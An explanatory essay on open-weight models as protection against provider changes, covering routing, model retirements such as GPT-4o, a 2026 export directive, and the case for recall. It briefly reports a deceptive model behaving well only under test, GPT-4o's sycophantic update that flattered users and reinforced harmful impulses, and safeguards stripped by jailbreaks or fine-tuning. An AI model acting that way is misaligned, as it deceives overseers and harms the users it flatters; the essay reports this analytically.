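# Open model weights as protection against provider-side behavior changes

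## What a provider can change and what a downloaded copy fixes

Most people who use large language models use hosted ones, which they can reach only through a company's servers, such as the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. The provider, meaning the company that develops or hosts a model and controls what its users receive, can change the model's behavior or withdraw it at any time. Some developers instead publish a model for anyone to download, and anyone with a copy can keep running that version whatever the developer does later. How much protection the copy gives depends on how much of the service it contains.

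### Weights and degrees of openness

A download contains mainly the model's weights. A language model is a neural network, made of simple calculating units arranged in layers, and each weight is a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. During training, software repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the network predicts its training examples well. Fine-tuning is further training that changes a finished model's weights, for instance to make it better at drafting legal documents. Between rounds of training, the weights stay the same, even when users converse with the model.

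An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. People often call such models "open source", but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that this is usually inaccurate, because most developers withhold the training data and training code, and some attach restrictive licences, as Meta does with its Llama models. A fully open model also comes with its data and code, free of restrictions on use. This difference matters less to someone who only wants to keep a model as it is, because the weights and the code that runs them are enough to produce answers. Training data and training code are useful to researchers who want to study how the model was made or train it again.

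Closed models also vary in how much access they allow. Some developers let nobody outside the company use a model, some offer it only through an app, and others sell access through an API, which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. A few let customers fine-tune the model through the API, but the customer never receives the weights, and the fine-tuned version stays on the provider's servers.

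### From a message to an answer

A message to a hosted model passes through several pieces of software before and after it reaches any weights. The order varies between products, but typically the application first combines the user's message with a system prompt, the earlier turns of the conversation and, if a memory feature is on, notes saved from past conversations. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the provider writes and the user normally does not see. A filter may check the combined text for forbidden content and block it. Routing software then assigns the message to one of several models.

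The chosen model's code splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and uses the weights to score every token that could come next. Software then draws one token at random, favoring high scores. A sampling setting called the temperature, T, controls how strongly it favors them. The usual formula gives each token a probability proportional to e^(score/T). If there were only two candidates, with scores of 2 and 1, the software would pick the first about 73% of the time at T = 1 and about 88% at T = 0.5, with the same weights and the same question. The software appends its pick and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Reasoning models generate intermediate steps first, and another setting controls how many. Finally, an output filter may check the answer before the user reads it.

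Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. Someone who downloads weights gets only the model. The table shows what happens to each layer.

| Layer | What a provider can do to a hosted model | What a downloaded copy does |
|---|---|---|
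| Weights | Replace or fine-tune them, sometimes under the same name | Fixes them, unless the holder alters them |
| System prompt | Rewrite it | Leaves it to the user |
| Sampling and reasoning settings | Change the defaults or the options | Leaves them to the user |
| Routing | Send a message to another model | Lacks it |
| Input and output filters | Add, tighten or remove them | Lacks them, unless the user installs some |
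| Memory features | Redesign, limit or drop them | Lacks them, unless the user adds software |
| Price and access | Raise prices, cut allowances, retire the model | Ends the provider's say, and leaves the running costs to the user |

Strictly speaking, a downloaded copy fixes in place only the item in the first row. In most of the other rows, it gives the user control or simply has fewer components around the model, and the user's experience then depends on what they build.

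A provider can make a model refuse dangerous requests by placing a filter around it or by training refusals into the weights. A downloaded copy includes the trained refusals but not the filter. Its holder can remove those refusals by fine-tuning, so the copy is "fixed" only in the sense that the provider can't change its weights.

A provider stores a user's history in its database, not in the model's weights, so a fresh download of a model that someone has used for a year contains nothing from that year. When OpenAI retired its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. A download preserves the model but not the conversations, though a user who has saved them can feed them back in.

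*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, which makes a component available, from access, which is the practical ability to use it. Running Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models of its time, took at least eight high-end graphics chips at reduced numerical precision, which cost at least $200,000 before servers and electricity. At the original precision, the chips alone cost about $300,000. Small models can run on a personal computer. People who cannot afford the hardware for a large model can rent machines by the hour and install it there, or pay a hosting company to run it for them. Using a hosting company brings back much of what the download was meant to avoid, since the host controls the filters, the settings and the price. However, its customers can take the same weights to another host, which customers of a closed model cannot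 do.

### Changes that leave the weights alone

The outer layers would matter little if the weights settled nearly everything about a model's behavior. An episode at Anthropic in the spring of 2026 suggests otherwise. Users of Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, had complained for weeks that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes:

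- On March 4 the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long waits made the program appear frozen. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26 it introduced a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn, once a session had sat idle for over an hour. The program came across as forgetful and repetitive until a repair on April 10.
- On April 16 it added a length limit to the system prompt: 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 in a final reply. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop in performance, and the company removed the line on April 20.

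InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the weights stayed the same throughout and that customers who used the models directly through the API noticed nothing, though this is the provider's own account. No company could have imposed these three changes on someone running a downloaded copy. But the same faults can arise in software that users assemble themselves, and even Anthropic, with its engineers and test suites, needed more than a week to find the bug.

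This kind of software around a model is called a harness or scaffolding, and Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) lists the freedom to build one's own as an advantage of open weights. Providers often change their harnesses. In January 2026, OpenAI edited GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt to make the model more conversational. The same month, it reduced GPT-5.2 Thinking's thinking time on two settings and, by mistake, on a third. It restored the third setting 25 days later.

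Users can rarely tell which layer has changed. Solaiman and colleagues warn that an interface can hide the filters beneath it and distort people's impression of the model. When GPT-5 launched with a router in August 2025, William Falcon, head of the AI company Lightning AI, told Fortune (2025) that outsiders could not know whether GPT-4 had used one too.

### The routing change of September 2025

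Routing became a public dispute in September 2025. On September 2, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". OpenAI gave safety as its reason, saying its tests showed that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and better resist attempts to get around them.

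In late September, users of GPT-4o, an older model with a devoted following, noticed answers that did not sound like it. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then confirmed that OpenAI had started testing the model-switching system. In his statement, which the software developer and blogger Willison (2025) reproduced, Turley said that the system could switch models in the middle of a chat, but only temporarily and message by message. He added that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked.

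If a user who had selected GPT-4o was chatting about dinner and then mentioned a recent death in the family, the system might send that message to GPT-5. It could switch back to GPT-4o when the conversation returned to dinner plans. This required no change to GPT-4o's weights. Users could get a model they had not chosen for the messages that perhaps mattered most, and the tone of the reply was the only sign of the switch unless they asked. On October 3 OpenAI changed the routing again and began sending such messages to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model it had trained to handle distress better, if the user had selected a non-reasoning model or left the choice to ChatGPT.

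Nobody outside OpenAI could have avoided this by running GPT-4o at home, because the company had not published its weights. A home copy would have answered every message itself, including those from users in crisis, for whom OpenAI judged a different model safer. OpenAI described the switch to another model as a safeguard, though some users regarded it as a broken promise.

A provider can also remove routing. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* cites a WIRED report that OpenAI later removed the automatic router for free users and those on its $5 plan, who then received the fastest and cheapest model of the series by default.

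### Three things to keep

A user who objects to such changes may want to keep access to a model, its exact behavior, or the product around it. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI announced changes to all three. ChatGPT users would lose access to GPT-4.5 after thirty days and to o3, a reasoning model, after ninety. OpenAI also changed the behavior of GPT-5.5 Instant without changing its name, giving it a more natural writing style with fewer bullet points, which many people may have welcomed. With that update, it also changed the product by removing canvas, a workspace for writing and code, from the GPT-5.5 models.

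A downloaded copy secures access for as long as the holder has working hardware. It also largely secures the model's behavior, since the weights don't change, although the user must keep the prompt and settings constant, and small numerical differences between machines can still occur. It does not secure the product built around the model. Someone who valued GPT-4o for its voice mode, its memory of past conversations and its place in a phone app would have received none of these with the weights.

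The wishes are distinct in practice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) analyzed 61,846 posts on X from the campaign to keep GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired from ChatGPT in February 2026. The posts discussed continued access, but also how the model behaved, how that behavior had changed while it was still available, and how the company had managed the changes. Wu collected only posts with the campaign's hashtag, so they show what committed objectors cared about, not how common such concerns are among all users.

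### What release gives up

Recalling a model means withdrawing or replacing every copy in use. The provider of a hosted model can do this with one decision. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a new version of its reasoning model o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, because its monitoring tools had detected a rise in flagged content. A developer that has published weights can offer a repaired version, but it reaches only those who choose to install it. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call such releases "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model later, but nobody can reverse that.

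Once a provider releases a model's weights, it can no longer change existing copies, and no one can recall them. The loss of control that protects users from an unwelcome personality change also prevents the provider from making an urgent repair to those copies. People disagree about whether the protection is worth this drawback, and whether users could get enough protection some other way.

Advocates of releasing weights argue that users are protected against a provider only when they have a copy the provider cannot change or withdraw. Those who want models to remain recallable respond that capable models will turn out to have dangerous flaws, and that someone must then be able to withdraw or fix every copy. Intermediate proposals, such as CFG's *Beyond the binary*, would make the openness of each release depend on demonstrated safety and on context. Another approach leaves the weights with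 the provider but uses contracts, regulation or public commitments to constrain what it does, for example by committing it to give notice before retiring a model or to keep dated versions unchanged.

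## The case for releasing weights so that users can keep a model

Some people want developers to publish weights because it makes software cheaper or markets more competitive. The argument considered here is narrower. Someone relies on a particular model and wants to be sure of still having it next year. Users whose favorite model a company has retired make this argument. So do businesses and governments that fear depending on one supplier, and researchers who need to repeat an experiment. Put in its strongest form, it runs like this:

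1. The provider of a hosted model can change or withdraw it alone, without the consent of the people who use it.
2. Providers have done so against the wishes of users who relied on a model, and after assurances that led those users to expect otherwise.
3. A government can make a provider do so, even when the provider objects.
4. A copy of the weights on a machine that neither of them controls is immune to both.
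5. Nothing short of such a copy gives the same security.
6. That security is worth what release costs other people.

If all six claims are true, developers should release the weights of models that people depend on. Advocates mostly defend the first four and often leave the last two unstated. Some add that a provider's power is objectionable even if the provider never uses it, because freedom means not living at another's discretion. Political philosophers call this non-domination. The argument above does not depend on that idea, since it is based on cases in which providers and governments did use their power.

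### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

The case that advocates cite most is GPT-4o. OpenAI launched it in May 2024, and it remained ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, by Wu's count. On August 7, 2025, the company made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Protests began within hours. A few days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o", and said that paying customers could keep the model, without giving an end date. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he also said OpenAI would watch usage when deciding how long to keep it.

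On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, together with GPT-4.1 and two smaller models. OpenAI (2026) said it was doing so mainly because only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and because its successors had improved in the ways users had asked for. It said it had brought GPT-4o back in August because some subscribers needed time to move work such as creative brainstorming to a newer model, and because they preferred GPT-4o's warmth. According to the company, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had since gained more personality and settings for tone and enthusiasm. It added that retiring old models let it concentrate on those that most people use.

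The 0.1% figure was itself disputed. Quiroz-Gutierrez put it at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The #keep4o campaign to save the model assumed that OpenAI had counted against some 800 million users, which would make it 800,000. The campaign also objected, with reason, that most of those users had free accounts and could not select GPT-4o. If one user in twenty had a paid account, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of the people who had the choice. Campaigners said that routing had lowered the figure further by moving people to GPT-5 until they manually switched back. OpenAI's point that most customers had moved on still holds, because even 2% is a small minority.

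Whether OpenAI broke its word is harder to settle. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) lists several assurances, though this is the campaign's own account. It says that in August 2025 Altman promised "plenty" of notice before any future retirement. On October 29 he said during a livestream that OpenAI had no plans to retire GPT-4o, and he answered "Yes" when asked whether adults would get older models back without rerouting. In late November a spokesperson said there was no schedule for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI later gave users fifteen days' notice of its retirement.

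Fifteen days is short notice for someone who has built a business routine around a model. But a company that says in October that it has no plans or schedule for retiring a model has not promised to keep it, and can still decide in January to retire it. Advocates of release can accept this point and use it to support their case, because many subscribers took OpenAI's statements as commitments, renewed their subscriptions, and then discovered that the statements had committed OpenAI to very little.

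### What the campaign asked for

The press release demanded that OpenAI restore GPT-4o in ChatGPT, publish the text-only weights of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and apologize. Text-only weights would have left out GPT-4o's handling of sound and images, but a smaller request may have seemed easier to grant.

The campaign argued that if OpenAI considers these models obsolete and no longer worth running, it should give the weights to people who disagree. Campaigners described GPT-4o as an accessibility aid, particularly for neurodivergent people, and argued that such a tool resembles a public utility. They cited their own survey of 604 people, in which 47% of those who used the model for accessibility reported that their therapists viewed it positively. A campaign's survey of its supporters can't establish how the model affected users in general, but it shows why these people did not regard GPT-5.2 as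 a replacement, despite OpenAI's customization menu.

However, the condition does not quite fit what OpenAI had said. In its notice, OpenAI described the older models as little used, not worthless, and it did not change their API availability at that point.

A Change.org petition with at least 463 signatures, *Save GPT-4o* (2026), asked for the weights under a non-commercial research licence, "with appropriate safety measures". The press release called for an "uncensored" model, so the campaigners did not agree on what a released GPT-4o should be. The petition also asked OpenAI for a simple interface for people who cannot code. Its requests are hard to reconcile, because most people who cannot code would need somebody to run the model for them, and a non-commercial licence would stop hosting companies from selling that service.

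Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that some users were setting up their own versions of GPT-4o at home, using the API and training on the original model. Neither method produces a copy. Software that sends each message to the API changes the interface, but OpenAI still controls the model. On February 17 it withdrew the API version that tracked the one in ChatGPT, leaving only older dated versions. Training another model on GPT-4o's answers, a technique called distillation, can capture its habits of phrasing and tone. But the new model is trained only on the answers the user has collected, and it may depart from the original as soon as a conversation turns to a new subject.

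### Two studies of the protest

Two researchers have examined what the protesters wrote. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzes 1,482 English-language posts that carried the hashtag on X between August 6 and 14, 2025, around the time of the first removal. Two coders read every post. About 13% described practical dependence, such as a creative business built around the model, and about 27% described attachment to it as a companion. About 6% expressed both, and well over half fitted none of the study's categories.

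Lai then asked when complaints turned into claims about rights, using software to search each post for phrases about losing a choice and for the language of rights, consent and fair treatment. Rights language appeared in 27.7% of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice and in 14.9% of the others. Among posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", the share was 51.6%. Expressions of grief and betrayal showed no comparable pattern. Lai thinks people mourned GPT-4o because they were attached to it, and protested in terms of rights because someone had made the decision for them. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

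This supports the view that at least some users objected to the provider's power as well as to the loss of the model. The evidence is thin, though. The 51.6% figure represents 16 of 31 posts, and all the posts in the study came from only 381 accounts, so a few prolific writers could change the results. The two measures are also similar, because complaining of having no choice is close to making a claim about rights. Lai presents the link as an association and calls the jump at coercive language suggestive.

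The campaign went much further in its press release, citing the study as proof that people deprived of choice are twice as likely to join the resistance. Lai could not have shown that, because every post in the sample already carried the campaign's hashtag.

Wu's later and larger study shows what campaigners wanted done. Its posts came from 6,270 accounts, in 38 languages, and ran from August 2025 to March 2026. A language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted them according to written definitions. Of the 27,560 posts that made a specific demand or objection, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain itself or accept responsibility, and 42% wanted access to GPT-4o restored or maintained. About 21% opposed interventions in the model's behavior, such as routing, and 20% called for more control by users. (A post could count in more than one group.)

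Only 976 posts, or 3.5%, asked for long-term preservation or independent use. This category is broader than demand for weights, since it also includes requests for fixed versions, archives and exports of chat histories. But it may also miss some requests for weights, because Wu's rules kept at most two demands per post besides access and counted a hashtag such as #OpenSource4o only if the text also made the request. Wu has not yet tested how reliably the demands were sorted, and sorting errors affect small categories most.

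So even among committed objectors, only a minority asked for published weights. That does not refute the argument for releasing them, since people may need a protection they have not thought to ask for, and many may have assumed that OpenAI would never agree. But advocates can't present release as what the movement as a whole wanted. In posts that asked for preservation, public value (27%) and users' rights (26%) were more common reasons than trust or attachment (15%), whereas in posts that asked simply for access, attachment was as common a reason as rights.

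In both studies, few people wrote about moving to another model. Lai connects this with users' belief that their companion existed only in GPT-4o on OpenAI's service. One user wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." For someone who thinks this way, good alternatives offer no protection, because only the same model is acceptable.

### A shutdown by government order

The company made the decision in the GPT-4o case, but in June 2026 the US government restricted access to two Anthropic models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefense partners on June 9. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, it received an export-control directive, a type of order governments use to keep sensitive technology from foreigners. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026),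 a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it. The directive barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said it was complying with the directive but disagreed with it. It understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards, and it described the one it had reviewed as narrow. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law, but it did not think the directive had followed such a process.

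The suspension lasted almost nineteen days. On June 26 the government allowed a set of US organizations to use Mythos 5 again. The set included more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1.

How much customers lost depended on what they had built. Anthropic's other models kept working. Notion (2026), a maker of workplace software, recorded in its status log that it had disabled Fable 5 for 18 days and 19 hours and had moved customers' automated agents to an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8. It classed the incident as minor. But Haitham Mengad, co-founder of an AI-assisted music startup, told the newspaper Dawn that Fable had changed how he worked, and that losing it made him realize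 "it's almost like a drug".

The service also differed somewhat when it returned. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model came back with a stricter classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. At first, most subscription plans let people spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and after that it required paid credits.

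For advocates of release, this case is in some ways better than GPT-4o's because it doesn't depend on showing that the provider was careless or insincere. Anthropic wanted to keep serving its customers and could not, so even a perfectly trustworthy company would have been no protection. It was also not quite an isolated event. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that OpenAI was asked to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. According to Dawn, OpenAI agreed to let the government approve each customer.

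If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on June 9, a company in Berlin with a copy and the hardware to run it could have kept working through the suspension. But it would also have held something close to Mythos 5, because the two products share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards, and the download would not have included Fable 5's classifiers. The release would have given everyone else the same access to a model that Anthropic had reserved for selected partners because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws.

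### Businesses and states

Few businesses expected Anthropic to release the weights of its best model, but some decided to keep an open-weight model in reserve. Around the time of the suspension, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model that any company could download and that came close to the leading American models on several benchmarks. Oren Michels, who runs the software company Barndoor AI, told Dawn that anything built entirely on one frontier model (one of the most capable available) becomes much less reliable if that model can suddenly disappear.

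Dawn also reported that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. The directive can explain little of this drop, since it came in mid-June and customers were already leaving closed models because of rising prices.

On July 24, 2026, Microsoft published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter with more than 200 signatories. The signatories argue that customers do not want to be locked into a single provider or lose the capabilities they build up over time. They say open weights let organizations control their own data, adapt models to their needs and run them where they like. They connect this to sovereignty, by which they mean that an institution or country can run the technology it depends on without someone else's permission. They warn that a few closed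 models would become single points of failure for everyone who relies on them.

The letter refers to American sovereignty, but the June directive probably made the point more vivid to people in other countries. The US government had shown that it could cut off foreign users of an American service within hours. A foreign ministry or hospital with its own copy of a model would not face that risk, whether the developer was American or Chinese.

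Many of the signatories would profit from the policy they recommend. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out computers for running open models, and NVIDIA and AMD sell the chips. Hugging Face distributes open models, Together AI and Fireworks AI charge for running them, and Meta and Mistral have built some. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not sign. The signatories' interests don't make their argument wrong, but they do affect what the signatories ask for. They urge policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely and to fund computing for startups and researchers, but they don't ask any company to release anything. OpenAI could therefore sign the letter five months after retiring GPT-4o without having published the model's weights, and a user who lost GPT-4o would gain nothing if the letter succeeded.

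Business advocates of open weights may not want to keep a particular model. Mozilla.ai's *Open Source Is Not a Virtue* argues that models come and go, and that a company should own the software that chooses between them, handles failures and tests the results. Mozilla.ai is developing such software, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. Still, many companies would agree that they want to be able to leave a supplier, which they can do by switching to a better model. Somebody who misses Rui, or a hospital that has spent a year validating one model for one task, needs the old model to remain available. Open weights serve both groups, but companies that only want to be able to switch can often manage with several competing closed providers.

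### Repeating an experiment

Researchers need access to old models to check each other's results. They increasingly use language models as instruments, for example to sort thousands of documents, and they also study the models themselves. If the provider has altered or retired the model used in either kind of study, a different result could mean that the first study was wrong or only that the model is different.

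In Wu's study, for example, GPT-4o mini did the sorting, and Wu notes a warning from earlier research that model updates can affect such results. An early reliability check shows how much the choice of model can matter. Five language models and one person labeled the same 200 posts by the reasons people gave for wanting GPT-4o. Wu scored each pair of answers by dividing the number of labels they shared by the number of distinct labels in the two answers combined. If one model answered "trust" and another answered "trust" and "conversational style", the score would be 1/2. Pairs of the five models averaged 0.71, where 1 would mean complete agreement.

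The models broadly agreed, but repeating the study with a different model would probably produce different percentages from the same posts. A researcher with a saved copy of the original model could rerun the sorting and find out whether the change of model caused the difference. GPT-4o mini's weights are not public, so this check is possible only while OpenAI still offers the same version.

Researchers have a stronger case for keeping a model when the model is itself the subject of study. When it is only an instrument, a finding that appears with just one version of one model may not be worth much, and science often gains more from testing a claim with different instruments than from repeating it with the same one. Wu plans to extend the comparison across models for this reason. But OpenAI's critics and defenders disagree about whether GPT-4o itself supported vulnerable people or fed their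 dependence on it. Outside researchers who want to study that question now have old transcripts and whatever versions remain in the API. With the weights, they could put new questions to the model and examine its internal workings, which an API does not expose.

### What critics deny

Few critics dispute that companies and governments can withdraw hosted models, or that they have done so. They disagree with the argument's later steps.

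Some doubt that keeping a copy protects users as well as advocates suppose. The copy is useful only if it still behaves like the model they valued when it runs on different machines with different surrounding software. A government can't switch off a downloaded model, but it can put pressure on the people who hold it and the companies that host it, or stop developers from releasing the next one. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that if officials regard models at the level of Mythos as risky, "China will also not want them to be open". Users could then keep older models but would still have to pay providers for access to the best ones.

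Others argue that users can be protected without having a copy of the model. Campaigners complained about fifteen days' notice, but a contract or a law could have guaranteed them a year. A provider can meet most of the demands that Wu counted, for explanations, continued access or a say in changes, without releasing weights. Advocates reply that a promise protects users only as far as the provider is able to keep it. This reply is strong in a case like the June directive, which would have overridden any contract between Anthropic and its customers, but much weaker for an ordinary retirement, which the company chooses freely.

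The deepest disagreement is over whether the security of keeping a model justifies the risk to other people. The letter of July 24 acknowledges that modified versions of released weights are "difficult to trace or reverse". During the June suspension Anthropic trained the new classifier, which it says blocks the reported jailbreak in more than 99% of cases, and every user of Fable 5 received it whether they wanted it or not. People with a downloaded copy could have ignored it. Anthropic also found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws, so copies without the classifier might have added little danger in that case. Critics of release expect a later flaw to be more serious.

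## The case for keeping the power to recall and repair

Anthropic could give every user of Fable 5 the new classifier because it had kept the weights on its own servers. For people who want capable models to remain recallable, the main reason not to publish weights is that the provider can still correct a model, even though it could use the same control to make the model worse.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes an alternative to open weights in which the developer lets people use an AI system at arm's length, ideally through a cloud service, but prevents them from modifying it or reverse-engineering it to get around the rules. The aim is to keep safe capabilities available while stopping dangerous ones from spreading.

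### Why some faults appear only after release

The power to recall a model matters because developers may not find every serious fault before release. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives several reasons to doubt that they can. People use general-purpose models in far more ways than any test covers. Some problems arise only when a model interacts with other systems or a determined attacker targets it, and others take time to develop. A deceptive model might also recognize a test and behave well only while it lasts. This was largely speculative in 2023, but Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often.

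A model can also become more dangerous while its weights stay the same, because people find better ways to use it. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises its hourly limit on customer requests. This makes it practical for the first time to run the model as an agent, a program that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. Opposition forces then use such agents in a campaign to destabilize a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, and raises it again months later, after identifying the culprits. If the company had published the weights, nobody could have imposed an hourly limit on private copies.

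A year of good behavior from a copy of a model is evidence of how it handles the ways people used it that year, but weaker evidence of how it will handle new uses. This is a problem for someone who wants to keep an old model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a faulty version of GPT-4o and withdrew it within days. It explained the episode twice, briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then, on May 2, at length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Willison (2025) had found the first explanation "relatively thin" but thought the second resembled a good report on a service outage. Nearly everything known about the causes comes from OpenAI.

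The company had already released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since the model's launch. For each one, it fine-tuned the model on examples of good answers and then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt and several reward signals score them on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. Software then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

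The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) in check.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' thumbs ratings score them 0.4 and 0.9. If training adds the thumbs score, multiplied by a weight w, to the main score, the frank answer gets 0.8 + 0.4w and the flattering one gets 0.5 + 0.9w. When w is above 0.6, training favors the flattering answer, even though nobody has told the model to flatter and the main signal still scores the frank answer higher.

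The model praised users too readily. According to OpenAI, it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a case Bloomberg reported in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness at the request of someone pretending to have an eating disorder.

OpenAI had tested the update before launch. The automated test results were generally good, but none of the tests it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, whereas this update put the users themselves at risk. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up ratings, which the updated model had been trained to earn, so the trial was badly suited to detecting sycophancy. Some expert testers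 said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the positive response in the trial, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored how people used the model over the weekend, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. The first users to receive the update therefore had it for four or five days.

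The rollback covered all use of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time, and users didn't have to install anything. It could not undo earlier conversations or what people had already done on the model's advice.

Advocates of release can also cite this episode, because the fault was a provider-side change. OpenAI had not announced the change in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. Someone running a downloaded copy of the previous GPT-4o would never have received it. But a downloaded copy offers this protection only if that version is good. If OpenAI had published the weights of the April version, people who downloaded them that weekend could still be using them.

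*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the rollback with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025. People were downloading it from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI could not reverse the release. The paper does not claim that gpt-oss-120b was sycophantic, but if it had been, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and the existing copies would have remained sycophantic.

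The comparison is plausible. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI wrote that its open models had a personality similar to that of the models in ChatGPT because it had trained them with similar methods. It also acknowledged that it could not add safeguards or revoke access once attackers had altered a released model. Before release, it therefore fine-tuned a copy as an attacker might, to see whether the result would be dangerous in biology or cybersecurity. These tests are not designed to find a fault like the one in April, which OpenAI recognized by watching people use the model.

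### The powers a provider gives up

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a developer can do with a hosted model but not with a downloaded copy. The table gives the main items and their purposes, mostly as O'Brien and colleagues describe them.

| Power | What it is for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring use | Noticing faults and abuse early, and tracing abuse to an account | OpenAI recognized the April fault within three days of starting the rollout |
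| Rate limits | Slowing large-scale misuse while ordinary use continues | A cap on requests slows the mass production of misinformation |
| Revoking access | Stopping particular users without punishing the rest | A provider blocks one group, or everyone except vetted customers |
| Updating safeguards | Closing gaps that people discover after release | A new filter stops answers that contain malware |
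| Discontinuing the model | Ending harm that narrower measures can't stop | Microsoft shut down Tay, a chatbot that produced toxic messages, after 16 hours |

The first four powers matter partly because they can make the fifth unnecessary. O'Brien and colleagues treat them as a toolbox, so a provider facing a limited problem can restrict one feature or one group of users. They say their framework does not apply to open models, because nobody could enforce most of these restrictions.

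O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that shutting down a model can break the software customers have built on it, and that in some industries the interruption could cause serious economic harm or even deaths. Microsoft withdrew Tay in 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model that invented facts, in three days, but neither had been available long enough for many people to depend on it. The researchers worry that companies will hesitate more as their models become embedded in other products. A provider may therefore be slowest to recall a faulty model when it has the most users. The researchers recommend arranging replacements in advance, particularly for customers whose work affects safety.

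Hosting a model doesn't give a provider complete control either. Tse and colleagues point out that a provider has only a limited view of what customers eventually do with its model, and that customers have used fine-tuning services to override the safeguards of hosted models. But a provider that discovers such misuse can close the customer's account or stop offering fine-tuning.

### Fixes that nobody has to install

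An open-weight developer can publish a fix but, as Bengio and colleagues note, cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt it, whereas a company hosting a closed model can apply one everywhere at once. Developers who build a released model into their own products inherit its flaws, including any that attackers can exploit.

Tse and colleagues add that many applications may depend on a few open models, so one unrepaired flaw can cause failures in many of them at once.

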